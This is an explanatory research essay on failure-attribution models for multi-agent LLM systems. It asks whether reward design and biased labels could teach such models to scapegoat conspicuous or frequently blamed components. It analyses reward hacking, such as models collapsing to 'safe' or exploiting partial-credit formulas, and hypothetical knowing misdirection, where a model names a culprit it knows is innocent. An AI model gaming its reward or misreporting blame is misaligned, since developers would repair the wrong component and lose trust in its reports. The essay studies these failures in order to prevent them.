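# Could models trained to assign blame learn to scapegoat the most convenient component?

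## What a blame-assigning model does and what would count as scapegoating

Failure attribution means finding which part of a system caused it to fail. Engineers have long done this by hand, reading logs and rerunning programs. Since 2025, researchers have tried to automate the work with language models, mostly for systems in which several language-model agents share a task. An attributor is a model that reads the record of a failed run and names the component or step responsible.

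A zero-shot judge is a general model that assigns blame from a prompt alone. Developers make a trained attributor by adjusting a model's weights on failures labelled with the component recorded as the culprit. This training rewards the model for agreeing with the label. The model could earn the reward by working out what went wrong, but it could also earn much of it by learning which component the labels usually blame. It would then be doing what people in organisations do when they blame whoever is easiest to blame.

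An agent here is a language model with tools, some memory and a loop in which it acts, looks at the result and acts again. In a multi-agent system, each agent has a role, such as planning, browsing the web, or writing and running code. The agents pass instructions and results to each other, and the system stores every message and tool call, in order, in a record called the trace. A component is anything that can be blamed for a bad outcome, whether an agent, a tool, a memory store, a single step or a person.

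*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how one invented fact or misrouted message in these systems can set off a cascade of errors whose origin is hard to trace. In an example from *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), a program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu as the two presidential birthplaces farthest apart. A later agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reached the final answer. The agent that introduces an error and the agent that passes it on look much the same to someone reading backwards from the wrong answer.

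Assigning blame by hand is slow. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) had three experts label 184 failed runs, which took about 84 hours, and each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of the cases. Developers still want these labels for debugging, turning failed runs into training data, and building systems that correct themselves. In the production setting of *CARE* (2026), which concerns customer-service agents, the verdict is also used to choose the repair, so a wrong verdict means the fix is applied in the wrong place.

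### The decisive error

*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a failed run that shows the difficulty. The task was to find the region with the highest infant-formula sales in a company's data for the first quarter of 2024. At step 2, the web agent fetched a file with the wrong date. At step 6, the coding agent's program threw a visible execution error. Evidence that the file was wrong surfaced only at step 11, and the system's final answer, "North", was incorrect.

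On this trace, Qwen3-8B, a small general model, blamed the coding agent at step 6. Claude Sonnet 4 suggested that the problem at step 6 might have an underlying cause. AgenTracer-8B, which the researchers trained from Qwen3-8B on failures with known culprits, named the web agent at step 2.

Why is step 2 the right answer? The usual definition comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues, and it rests on an imagined correction. Write $\tau$ for the trace, and let $Z(\tau)=1$ if the run failed and $0$ if it succeeded. Now take the action of agent $i$ at step $t$, replace it with a correct one, keep everything before it, and let what follows adjust. Call the new run $\tau^{(i,t)}$. The pair $(i,t)$ is a decisive error if

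$$Z(\tau)=1 \quad\text{and}\quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)})=0,$$

that is, if fixing this one action turns failure into success. When several actions pass the test, the target is the one with the smallest $t$. The decisive error is therefore the earliest action whose correction would have saved the run.

Repairing the program at step 6 still leaves the system computing on the wrong file, while fetching the right file at step 2 gives every later step correct data. So the coding agent made a mistake that did not decide the outcome.

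"Let what follows adjust" can be read in two ways. Zhang, Yin and colleagues adjust the later actions "to ensure correctness", while *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reruns the system from the corrected step. The two readings can give different answers. Suppose the coding agent would have crashed on the right file too, and never recovered. On the first reading, step 2 is still decisive, because the later steps are corrected along with it. On the second, the rerun fails, so step 2 is not decisive. Neither is step 6, so the run has no single decisive error. Picking the earliest qualifying step is also a convention, and it settles ties in favour of early steps.

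The decisive error is easy to confuse with two related ideas. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes it from the origin, the earliest step at which the run went off course in a way that led to the failure. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from the final failure symptom, the point where the failure becomes observable. In the sales case, the symptom is the answer "North", which came many steps after the wrong download.

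The definition depends on what would have happened in a rerun, but hardly anyone performs one. *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) points out that both the human annotators and the model judges on the standard benchmark decide by inspecting logs. Their labels are therefore informed opinions about what a rerun would show, and some are wrong.

### Who&When and the scores since 2025

Researchers score attributors on agent-level accuracy, the share of failed runs in which the attributor names the right agent, and step-level accuracy, the share in which it names the exact step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) calls agent accuracy the strictly coarser measure, because one agent may act many times in a run. If one of the web agent's searches caused the failure, an attributor that blamed a later search by the same agent would get the agent right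 and the step wrong.

The standard benchmark is Who&When, a set of 184 labelled failures that Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected from 127 multi-agent systems. Of these, 126 come from teams of agents that an algorithm assembled for each task, with traces of at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system of five agents, with traces of up to 130 steps. The researchers asked GPT-4o to find what caused each failure by reading the whole trace at once, by judging it step by step, or by repeatedly splitting it and choosing the half it judged to contain the error.

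The best results were 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. These came from different methods, though people often quote them together. Reading everything at once gave the best agent score but a step score worse than random guessing. Going step by step gave the best step score.

*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the whole trace with a plain prompt, and then a version that its software had reorganised around the handoffs between agents. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had GLM-5.2 map how each step depended on earlier ones before assigning blame.

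| Attributor on Who&When | Agent (%) | Step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess, in Zhang, Yin and colleagues | 20.6 | 11.6 |
| GPT-4o, whole trace at once (2025) | 53.5 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o, step by step (2025) | 32.1 | 14.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, plain prompt, in Luo and colleagues | 65.8 | 28.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, reorganised trace, in Luo and colleagues | 69.6 | 46.2 |
| GLM-5.2 with dependency maps, in Deng and colleagues | 72.3 | 52.7 |

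The comparison is rough because the 2025 rows weight the benchmark's two halves equally and average over runs with and without the correct answer to the task. The later rows pool all 184 failures, and the Claude results were obtained with the correct answer supplied. Even so, step accuracy has more than tripled, but the best attributors still miss the step in nearly half of these runs. Long traces remain much harder. On LongRCA, a benchmark whose traces average 156 steps, Luo and colleagues report a best exact-step score of 23.6%.

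Attributors score far higher on Who&When Pro, where researchers insert a fault into a chosen step and so know which step is at fault. The trained attributor of Jin and colleagues finds the step in 91.4% of test runs there, compared with 45.4% and 33.3% on the two halves of Who&When. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reached 90.9% on Who&When Pro with a much simpler method, a linear ranker that counts words and word fragments. The same design reached 27.1% on the natural failures in another benchmark, TraceElephant.

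Part of that gap has a harmless explanation, since the injected traces have about six candidate steps each and the natural ones about 27, and there were far more injected failures to train on. But when Duan and colleagues hid the content words and the task description from the ranker, it still found 86.75% of the injected faults, so it is hard to argue that it relied on understanding what went wrong.

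A constant accuser names the same component or position every time without reading the trace, yet it can do surprisingly well at naming agents. On Who&When Pro, Duan and colleagues found that always accusing the agent that acted first is right 57.0% of the time. Qwen2.5-14B, the best of the three open language models they tested without training, scored 58.5%. A decent score for naming agents is therefore weak evidence that an attributor used the trace to find the cause.

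### Five explanations for the same wrong answer

Qwen3-8B's single answer in the earlier example is not enough to tell why it blamed the coding agent. At least five explanations fit, and they require different remedies.

The model may have made an honest mistake by missing the date on the file when it weighed the evidence. Errors of this sort aren't biased toward one component. Over many runs, they fall on the web agent, the planner and the coding agent roughly according to the difficulty of each case.

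Or the model may have relied on base rates. If the trace tells it little, the sensible guess is whichever component is guilty most often. Bayes' rule puts it this way:

$$P(\text{coder guilty}\mid\text{trace}) \propto P(\text{trace}\mid\text{coder guilty})\times P(\text{coder guilty}).$$

When the trace is equally likely whichever component is at fault, only the last term distinguishes between them. Removing evidence and checking which components the model wrongly blames helps distinguish reliance on that term from honest error. Honest mistakes are spread more widely, while base-rate guesses concentrate on the component that is usually at fault. The guesses stop concentrating there once someone adds a line to the trace stating plainly that the file covers the wrong quarter.

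A third possibility is that the model followed a cue, a surface feature that predicts the label without showing what caused the failure. Here the obvious candidate is the error message. A test would keep the wrong file at step 2, but make the coding agent's program run cleanly and have another agent hit a harmless error and recover from it. A model that follows the cue would switch its blame to the agent that now has the error message, while a model that relies on base rates would have no reason to change its answer. Cues can still be useful. Crashes often cause failures, which is why a model would learn to look for them.

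The habit might also exploit a flaw in a training reward. If the labels blame coding agents too often, or the reward gives partial credit for a close answer, a model can raise its reward by blaming the coding agent without getting better at finding causes. A single trace can't distinguish this from ordinary cue-following, since a model may have learned to associate crashes with fault from general text. The evidence has to come from training. One copy of the model can be trained on the flawed reward and another on a repaired reward, to see whether the habit grows only in the first. Another sign is that reward climbs while accuracy on properly rerun failures stays flat. This explanation does not fit Qwen3-8B in the sales case, because the researchers used it as an untrained baseline.

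The last explanation is knowing misdirection, in which the model has identified the web agent as the one at fault but names the coding agent anyway. A reward-exploiting model need not have identified the real culprit. Evidence of misdirection would therefore be a model that picks step 2 when asked which step to rerun to save the task but picks step 6 when asked who is to blame, and does so more often when the accusation brings it some advantage.

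Evidence from a model's internal states needs careful interpretation, because a gap between its activations and its answers could result from either concealment or inability. Jin and colleagues trained a small network to find the decisive step from the internal activations of Qwen3.5-27B. On the hand-built half of Who&When, the network was right 33.3% of the time, while the same Qwen model, answering in words, was right 17.2% of the time at best. This does not show that Qwen was hiding the answer, since the small network had learned from labelled failures how to use those activations and Qwen had not.

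Scapegoating means systematically blaming a component for reasons other than its part in causing the failure. It does not require intent, so even a ranker that only counts words could do it. Honest mistakes do not qualify because they are not systematic. When a case offers no useful evidence, guessing from base rates is defensible, although it disadvantages the component that is most often at fault. It becomes scapegoating when the model keeps making that guess against evidence in the trace. Systematic blame that follows a misleading cue or a faulty reward also qualifies, as does knowing misdirection that repeatedly targets the same kind of component.

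### What makes a component convenient to blame

A component can be an easy target in several ways, and one component may combine them.

- It is often labelled guilty. In the hand-built half of Who&When the web-browsing agent has the most guilty labels, and Zhang, Yin and colleagues found that all three of their GPT-4o methods also named it most often. That agreement is what good attribution would look like in aggregate, and also what habit would look like.
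- It is conspicuous. The coding agent's crash at step 6 left an error message. The wrong download at step 2 produced a file that looked like any other.
- It comes last. The final agent delivers the wrong answer, so the symptom sits in its step. Accusing the last step is a poor rule for natural failures: Duan and colleagues found it right in 0.8% of the 126 runs they took from Who&When.
- Something in the trace has already accused it. If a planning agent writes at step 7 that the code is broken, an attributor can repeat the charge without checking the file.
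- It is easy to repair. Rewording one agent's instructions usually costs less than rebuilding a tool that several teams share, so a verdict against the agent is the cheaper one to act on. *CARE* guards against a related error by rerunning failures with one part changed at a time, where that is feasible, and by keeping an "unknown" label for causes it cannot isolate. Otherwise the repair loop could teach the model to work around a broken tool.

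## What the training reward pays for

A model learns to habitually blame a convenient component only if training rewards it for doing so. AgenTracer-8B, the model that traced the wrong sales answer back to the web agent, is a good case to study because Zhang, Wang and colleagues published its training method, including the formula that scored its answers.

### How AgenTracer-8B gets its labels

The researchers ran six multi-agent systems on coding, mathematics and general question-answering tasks, then separated the failed runs from the successful ones.

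Replay supplied the labels for the failed runs. DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model, read the trace, any error messages and the correct answer to the task. Starting with the first step, it proposed a small correction that did not give away the solution, and the system ran again from that point. If the run still failed, DeepSeek-R1 tried the next step. The label recorded the first step whose correction made the run succeed and the agent that had acted at that step.

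The pipeline used fault injection on the successful runs. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a corrupted version of one step, and the system continued from it. If the run then failed, that step became the label; otherwise, the pipeline tried another step. Together, the two methods produced 2,476 labelled failures, 1,288 of them from coding tasks.

These labels come closer to the definition of a decisive error than a person's reading of a log does, because the system actually ran again. But a replay label marks only the earliest step that DeepSeek-R1 managed to repair. If the model failed to find a fix for the bad download in the sales case, the search would move on, and the label might land on a later step that should have caught the wrong date.

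Chance, by contrast, can put the label on too early a step. Agents built on language models rarely do exactly the same thing twice, so a rerun can succeed even though the corrected step was harmless. If that happened in one rerun out of ten, then in a run with five harmless steps before the real error, the label would fall on one of those harmless steps 41% of the time.

Fault injection makes the culprit more certain, but whoever chooses where to inject faults also chooses which components are at fault. The published algorithm picks steps at random, but the prompt for coding tasks has the model look for the most critical step and concentrate on steps that generate code. If the injections followed that prompt, the code-writing agent is at fault more often in the training data than it would be in natural failures.

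### The formula

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with a reinforcement learning method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For every trace, the model wrote eight answers, each containing some reasoning followed by an agent's name and a step number. Each answer received a score. GRPO compared the answers in the group and made the model more likely to give answers like the ones that scored better.

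The score for one answer is

$$R=\mathbb{I}_{\text{format}}\left(\lambda\, r_{\text{step}}+(1-\lambda)\, r_{\text{agent}}\right),\qquad r_{\text{step}}=\exp\left(-\frac{(\hat t-t^*)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $\hat t$ is the step the model names and $t^*$ is the labelled step. The agent score $r_{\text{agent}}$ is 1 if the model names the labelled agent and 0 otherwise. The format term $\mathbb{I}_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the answer has the required layout and 0 otherwise. The researchers set $\sigma=1$ and $\lambda=0.5$, so half of the reward depends on the agent and half on how close the named step is to the labelled one.

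The step score is bell-shaped. An exact hit scores 1, a miss by one step 0.61, by two 0.14, and by three about 0.01. Zhang, Wang and colleagues chose partial credit because it stabilises training. If near misses scored nothing, a model would have little to learn from in a long trace.

The model has to write some reasoning between the right tags, but the formula doesn't score its content, so a careful explanation and a superficial one get the same reward if they name the same agent and step. The format term also doesn't check that the named agent acted at the named step. An answer with the right agent and a step far from the correct one still gets about 0.5.

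Because this kind of training compares answers within a group, a habit that shows up in every answer is hard to undo. If all eight answers blame the same wrong agent, all eight get an agent score of 0, and that half of the reward does not push the model towards the right agent.

### What the training achieved

The table shows accuracy on the two halves of Who&When when the models did not have the correct answer to the task.

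| Model | Hand-built: agent (%) | Hand-built: step (%) | Algorithm-assembled: agent (%) | Algorithm-assembled: step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 39.5 | 3.5 | 60.3 | 5.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.9 | 3.4 | 59.5 | 21.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7 | 6.9 | 57.1 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.4 | 6.9 | 65.1 | 29.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0 | 19.0 | 51.1 | 38.8 |
| AgenTracer-8B | 63.8 | 20.7 | 63.7 | 37.3 |

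AgenTracer-8B's results were strong for a small model in 2025. With the correct answer supplied, it led in all four columns, and on the hand-built half its accuracy in naming the right agent was 12 percentage points higher than Claude Sonnet 4's and 26 points higher than GPT-4.1's. Some of its other leads were small. Without the answer, it found the right step in 12 of the 58 hand-built runs, while Claude Sonnet 4 found it in 11.

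On the algorithm-assembled half, training raised agent accuracy by only about three points but raised step accuracy from 5.6% to 37.3%. If the model had mainly learned to blame a favourite agent, agent accuracy would have risen more than step accuracy. On the hand-built half, agent accuracy rose by 24 points, which could reflect either better reading or a better sense of which kinds of agent tend to be at fault.

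AgenTracer-8B finds the step at fault in about a third of runs across both halves combined. Untrained judges, such as GLM-5.2 with dependency maps, have since outperformed it.

*ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) later compared attributors on an extended version of AgenTracer's own dataset, with less favorable results for AgenTracer. On 127 coding failures, AgenTracer named the right agent in 106 and the right step in 9. On 63 mathematics failures, it named the right step in 27 but the right agent in only 23, so in at least four runs it paired the right step with the wrong agent. The reward formula permits this mismatch, but inconsistent agent names in the data could also produce it.

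Jiang and colleagues may have tested a reproduction of AgenTracer-8B, since Jin and colleagues note that the model is not publicly available. The gap on coding tasks also appears in Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which was not trained to assign blame and scored 74.8% for the agent and 24.4% for the step on the same runs. If one engineer agent does most of the work in a coding team, naming that agent is easy even without training.

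### How later attributors differ

Other researchers kept the general approach but changed what the model is rewarded for. *GraphTracer* (2025) adds a score for tracing the path by which the error reached the final answer. This score is harder to get by always blaming the same component, because the model must also trace the path correctly. *Aegis* (2025) uses injected faults and tries several kinds of training, including one that contrasts successful runs with corrupted versions.

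*AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to monitor a run and decide after every step whether to let it continue or to raise an alarm and name the agent to blame. The training data include successful runs, so the right verdict is sometimes that nothing has gone wrong. A correct "safe" verdict earns +1, a correct alarm earns a weighted mix of the bell-shaped step score and an agent score, and confusing safe with unsafe earns −1.

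Before that stage, the model sees pairs of unfinished traces that are identical except that one also includes the faulty step. It must answer "continue" for the shorter trace and flag the longer one. Both traces contain the task description and the earlier steps, so the model can't use those to choose and has to react to the new step. It might still react to who took that step rather than to what was wrong with it.

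Zhang, Zhu and colleagues report that when they tried a single stage of reinforcement learning, the model collapsed into answering "safe" every time. Among these studies, this is the closest observed case to a model that always blames the same component, although this model blames none. If 80% of the unfinished traces in training are safe, a model that always answers "safe" gets an average reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 without reading any of them. The collapse can't be inevitable, however, because in the team's own ablation, a model trained with only the second stage scored 50.4 on a combined measure of finding the exact step and avoiding false alarms. The untrained model scored 21.1, and the model trained with both stages scored 66.4.

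The finished model raised a false alarm in 2.4% of safe runs, compared with 43.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In one of its published successes, a search agent returned the wrong town at step 3, and the model blamed the search agent but named step 5. That answer would earn partial credit of 0.57 with AgenTracer's settings.

Scout, a 4-billion-parameter model, marks every step of a run as correct or incorrect. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe the flaw in an obvious reward they could have used: the average of the share of correct steps the model leaves alone and the share of incorrect steps it catches. A model that marked every step as correct would score 1 on the first and 0 on the second, for an average of 0.5, without catching a single mistake. The researchers call this a reward-hacking trap.

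They solved this by multiplying the two shares, so the same lazy answer scores zero on a failed run. The product makes up 70% of the reward, and the other 30% is for correctly judging whether the run contains any mistake. They added the second part because without it, when no sampled answer catches a mistake, all of them would score zero and the model would learn nothing from comparing them.

A model that marks every step correct still earns the full reward on clean runs, so it would average 0.5 if half of the training runs were clean. The improvement is that it can no longer earn anything on failed runs, while a model that reads the trace can.

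### When the trace gives no clue

The next three calculations use invented numbers to work out which habits a reward like AgenTracer's would encourage. They do not measure how AgenTracer-8B behaves.

Suppose the labels name the orchestrator, the agent that hands out the work, in 50% of runs, the browser in 30% and the coder in 20%. Suppose also that the trace gives no hint about which of them failed. A model that always blames the orchestrator earns an average agent score of 0.50. A model that spreads its blame in the same proportions as the labels earns only

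$$0.5^2+0.3^2+0.2^2=0.38.$$

Over many runs, the second model gives a much more accurate picture of which agents cause trouble. Training would nevertheless favour the first.

Most real traces are more helpful than this. Suppose the trace identifies the faulty component in 60% of runs and gives no clue in the other 40%, and each component's share of the faults is the same in both groups. The policy with the highest expected reward follows the trace when it identifies the fault and blames the orchestrator otherwise. Since the orchestrator is at fault in half the runs, this policy earns 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.80.

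The model is 80% accurate, but in the other 20% of runs it always blames the orchestrator for another agent's failure. Anyone using these verdicts to decide which agent to rebuild would see the orchestrator blamed for 70% of failures, although it caused only 50%.

The same arithmetic can lead the attributor to blame the orchestrator even when weak evidence points to the coder. Because the orchestrator is at fault in 2.5 times as many labels as the coder, blaming the coder yields a higher expected reward only when the evidence fits a coding fault more than 2.5 times as well as an orchestration fault. This is sound Bayesian reasoning if the attributor later works on a system where faults occur in the same proportions. If the proportions came from a decision about where to inject faults, there is little reason to expect them to hold elsewhere, and the attributor would be biased against the orchestrator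 without justification.

### An innocent step between two suspects

On its own, the bell-shaped step score can also favor an answer that the model has ruled out. Suppose the model has narrowed the culprit down to step 4 or step 6, with each equally likely. Naming either one scores 1 half of the time and $e^{-2}\approx0.14$ the other half, for an average of 0.57. Naming step 5 scores 0.61 every time, because it is exactly one step away from the culprit in either case.

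The agent score can offset this, depending on who acted at each step. The table gives the average total reward under AgenTracer's formula.

| Answer | Three different agents | One agent at steps 4 and 6, another at step 5 | One agent at all three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 4 and its agent | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Step 5 and its agent | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Step 5 and step 4's agent | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

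When another agent acted at step 5, blaming that agent forfeits the whole agent score, so an honest accusation of step 4 gets a much higher reward. However, as the bottom row shows, naming step 5 while blaming the agent from step 4 gets slightly more than any consistent answer, and the format check accepts it. Requiring the named agent to have acted at the named step would remove this option. If the same agent acted at all three steps, the incentive to name the wrong step remains, but the answer still directs the developer to the right agent.

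The effect also occurs only when the model thinks no suspect is more than about 55% likely and the suspects are less than about $2.2\sigma$ apart. With $\sigma=1$, they must be exactly two steps apart. A wider bell would extend the effect to suspects farther apart, such as those four steps apart with $\sigma=2$.

The risk would matter most for an attributor trained only on the step score. In systems where an orchestrator takes a turn after every worker, the innocent step between two suspect workers always belongs to the orchestrator.

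### Copying the labellers' mistakes

Suppose the labels are systematically wrong. A conspicuous component, such as a coding agent that crashes, is at fault in 40% of runs. Labellers also wrongly blame it in a quarter of the remaining runs, or 15% of all runs.

An attributor that always finds the true culprit agrees with the labels in 85% of runs, while one that makes exactly the same mistakes as the labellers agrees in 100%. Training rewards only agreement with the labels, so it would pull a perfect attributor away from the right answers. Its score on a test set labelled by the same people would rise as it became less accurate.

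This incentive exists only if a model can predict the labellers' errors from the trace. If the errors are random, no model can learn which runs were mislabelled, and naming the true culprit remains the best policy, at 85%. But if the labellers tend to blame the coder whenever a crash appears near the end of the trace, a model can learn that pattern.

There is good reason to expect such patterns. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes "downstream contamination", in which later steps work from information corrupted by an early error. These steps often produce failed tool calls and repeated recovery attempts that stand out more than the original mistake. In one Who&When run, a wrong click at step 12 took the browser to an irrelevant page, and the agents spent the following steps on recovery attempts that also went wrong. The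 paper discusses this as a problem for software that scores each step separately, but a person skimming a long log would also be tempted to blame the later steps.

Of the three incentives, this one leads most directly to scapegoating, because the model would get more reward by ignoring the evidence even when it is clear. Labels based on reruns are less exposed to this problem than labels based on reading, since a crash that looks damning doesn't affect whether the corrected run succeeds.

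### Credit for abstaining

One way to change these incentives is to let the model answer "cannot tell" and give it some reward for doing so. AgenTracer-8B did not have this option. An answer that doesn't name an agent and a step fails the format check and gets no reward, so a guess never scores lower than admitting ignorance. Qi and colleagues' formal definition of the task includes an empty answer, but only for runs that did not fail. Similarly, the "safe" verdict in AgentForesight means that no decisive error has happened yet, so a model can't use it to report that something went wrong but it can't tell where.

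Suppose a correct accusation scores 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention $c$. The model then maximizes its expected score by accusing only when its leading suspect has a probability greater than $c$ of being at fault. If the orchestrator is at fault half of the time and $c=0.6$, the model scores better on a blank trace by abstaining than by accusing the orchestrator, so a model that always accuses the orchestrator loses its advantage.

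Choosing $c$ is difficult, though, because a model might be right only 40% of the time early in training. With $c=0.6$, it would get more reward by abstaining on every run than by answering. It might then never learn to read traces, much as AgentForesight's single-stage model settled on "safe". Introducing the credit for abstaining only after the model has become reasonably accurate would lower that risk.

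### Proper scoring rules

Another option is to ask for probabilities. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the probabilities it really holds. The logarithmic rule, for instance, pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. If the true probabilities are $q_i$ and the forecaster reports $p_i$, the average loss from misreporting is

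$$\sum_i q_i\log q_i-\sum_i q_i\log p_i=\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}\ge 0,$$

and it is zero only when the report is honest.

The Brier score, which penalizes the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, is easier to apply to the earlier example. Reporting 50% for the orchestrator, 30% for the browser and 20% for the coder gives an average penalty of 0.62. Blaming the orchestrator with certainty every time gives an average penalty of 1.00. The ranking therefore reverses, and a model that always blames the orchestrator does worse than one that reports honest probabilities.

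Some recent attributors are already trained in roughly this way. Jin and colleagues' training objective includes a logarithmic score on the probability that the model gives to the labelled step. If steps 4 and 6 are equally likely to be the culprit, the model maximizes its expected score on this part by giving each of them a probability of one half and the innocent step 5 zero. The other parts teach the model to separate the culprit from harmless steps, including the earlier steps that the model is most likely to mistake for the culprit, so the objective as a whole is not a pure scoring rule. Jiang and colleagues train their model with a similar logarithmic score, applied separately to every agent and every step.

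Both systems then name the candidate with the highest score, so a model that honestly gives the orchestrator 50% on every blank trace will name it every time, as the constant accuser does. Honest probabilities help developers only if developers see them, or if the system names no candidate when the highest score is below some threshold.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's step accuracy on Who&When rose from 22.3% to 43.5% when Jiang and colleagues added their own model's probabilities to its prompt.

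Proper scoring doesn't correct biased labels, because it rewards the model for honestly forecasting what the label will be. If the labellers predictably blame the coder after a crash, the model would score best by reporting with great confidence that the coder is guilty.

### Balanced culprits

Developers can also balance the training data so that each component is at fault equally often. With three agents, always blaming the same one then scores 0.33 on blank traces, as does any other way of guessing, so the reward no longer favors this policy but doesn't discourage it either. More usefully, even slight evidence against one agent is now enough to give blaming it a higher expected reward than blaming another.

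Rahman and colleagues similarly report that the positions of first mistakes in their benchmark are spread widely across the runs, so always naming the same step number fails.

If the coder causes most failures in practice, an attributor trained on data where each component is at fault equally often will blame the coder too rarely, unless someone corrects for the real rates afterwards. Equal totals can also hide an imbalance within particular kinds of run. For example, the coder might be at fault in a third of all training runs but in nine out of ten of those that contain an error message, so a model could still learn to blame the coder when it sees an error message.

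### When reading the trace pays

These calculations start from traces that don't show which component was at fault. When a trace does show this, a model that reads it does better than one that follows any fixed habit of blame, and training should reward reading it. In the example above, always blaming the orchestrator scored 0.50, and reading the informative 60% of traces raised that to 0.80.

The results support this up to a point. Jin and colleagues found that always naming the first step is right in 16.1% of runs on the algorithm-assembled half of Who&When and 1.7% on the hand-built half. AgenTracer-8B scored well above that, at 37.3% and 20.7% respectively, on traces it had not seen in training. It must have learned more than to favour one position, though what it learned could include cues that merely accompany errors as well as the causes of failure.

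Traces also contain usable evidence that doesn't come from the labels. In *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, Oh, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much more probable each action was under a fully trained model than under an earlier version of it, and blamed the step with the lowest score. Without training on failure labels, their method came close to AgenTracer-8B on the hand-built half. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues compared the internal activations for each step with those from other failed runs, then traced suspicion back from later steps to the earlier ones they depended on. They used labelled runs only to choose the method's settings, and found the right step in 47.6% of test runs from the algorithm-assembled half and 34.5% from the hand-built half.

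The reply works well for the first two incentives, since the first shrinks as blank traces become rarer and the second disappears once the model can identify one component as the most likely cause. It does not work well for the third. The better a model can detect the crash that misled the labellers, the better it can predict when they blamed the coder, so more careful reading brings its answers closer to their labels but no closer to the component actually at fault.

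## Which components the labels favour

Blaming by habit can improve a model's score only if the labels are predictable. Researchers test this by hiding most of the trace and measuring how often a simple rule still picks the component labelled as the cause. If a rule that uses only the length of the run does well, a trained attributor can do well in the same way, without working out what went wrong.

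Predictable labels can still be correct, since one agent may really cause most of the failures. Two audits from October 2026 checked several of the field's benchmarks in this way.

### Runs in which the agent gave up

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents that handle airline and shop requests from a simulated customer. A run succeeds if the company's database ends up in the right state. In most of the failures, the agent stopped early or passed the customer to a human, leaving the request unfinished.

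It is hard to say which step decided a failure like this, so the researchers replayed each run and checked after every step whether making the correct database changes from that point could still produce the right result. A step that switched the answer from yes to no, as cancelling the wrong booking might, was the decisive error. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had such a step. In the other 530, the agent could still have finished the task, so by convention the label went to the point where it gave up, usually at or near the end of the run.

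These labels are very easy to predict. In smaller batches of runs on the same tasks, always naming the last step matched the label in 67% of failed airline runs by Llama-3.1-70B and 88% of those by Llama-3.1-8B. On shop requests, it matched 96% of the time for the smaller agent. GPT-4o read the runs and still did worse than this rule, because it tended to look for an early cause. In 32 of the larger agent's longer runs, GPT-4o named one of the first two steps 18 times and the labelled step only 6 times.

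Part of that shortfall comes from the definition. When Naagarajan and Streif told another model, Mistral-Small-24B, that the label would be the give-up point, its accuracy on the smaller agent's airline runs rose from 41% to 85%.

The rule's advantage disappears when the labels come from replay. On 38 failures with a confirmed decisive step, the best rule based on position alone was right 44.2% of the time. A random guess would be right 42.5% of the time because these runs are so short. Thirty-eight runs are too few to rank attributors, but the average position of the decisive step also moved from near the end of the run to just before the middle.

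The same labelling convention can favour the last step heavily in one system and hardly at all in another. Naagarajan and Streif chose the convention themselves and present the runs above as an illustration of a badly skewed benchmark. When the agent was Qwen2.5-7B, which more often did real damage to the database, the last step carried the label in only 15% of failures. The share of failures with a step that replay can confirm also varies, from 7.6% for a coding agent to 87.4% for GPT-4.1 handling telecom support.

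### Positional lift

Naagarajan and Streif propose subtracting whatever an attributor could have scored from position alone. They call the result positional lift:

$$L=\text{Acc}(f)-A_{\text{pos}}.$$

Here $\text{Acc}(f)$ is the step accuracy of attributor $f$, and $A_{\text{pos}}$ is the highest accuracy achieved by always naming the first, middle or last step. As a check, the best of these three rules is also picked on one half of the runs and scored on the other, so that a rule can't look good by luck. An attributor with a reliably positive lift must have used something besides these positions, though that could be a revealing phrase rather than the cause. A negative lift doesn't prove that an attributor ignored the trace, as GPT-4o's search for early causes shows.

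The table shows the correction applied to published results on Who&When. RAFFLES, CORRECT and CHIEF are attributors from other research groups. The lift counts as reliable if its 95% interval excludes zero.

| Attributor | Half of Who&When | Step accuracy (%) | Lift (points) | Reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFFLES | Algorithm-assembled | 51.6 | +35.7 | Yes |
| AgenTracer-8B, given the correct answer | Algorithm-assembled | 42.9 | +27.0 | Yes |
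| CORRECT | Algorithm-assembled | 38.1 | +22.2 | Yes |
| AgenTracer-8B, without it | Algorithm-assembled | 37.3 | +21.4 | Yes |
| Best of Zhang, Yin and colleagues | Algorithm-assembled | 25.4 | +9.5 | No |
| CHIEF | Hand-built | 29.3 | +17.2 | Yes |
| RAFFLES | Hand-built | 27.6 | +15.5 | Yes |
| AgenTracer-8B | Hand-built | 20.7 | +8.6 | No |
| CORRECT | Hand-built | 17.2 | +5.1 | No |
| Best of Zhang, Yin and colleagues | Hand-built | 8.6 | −3.4 | No |

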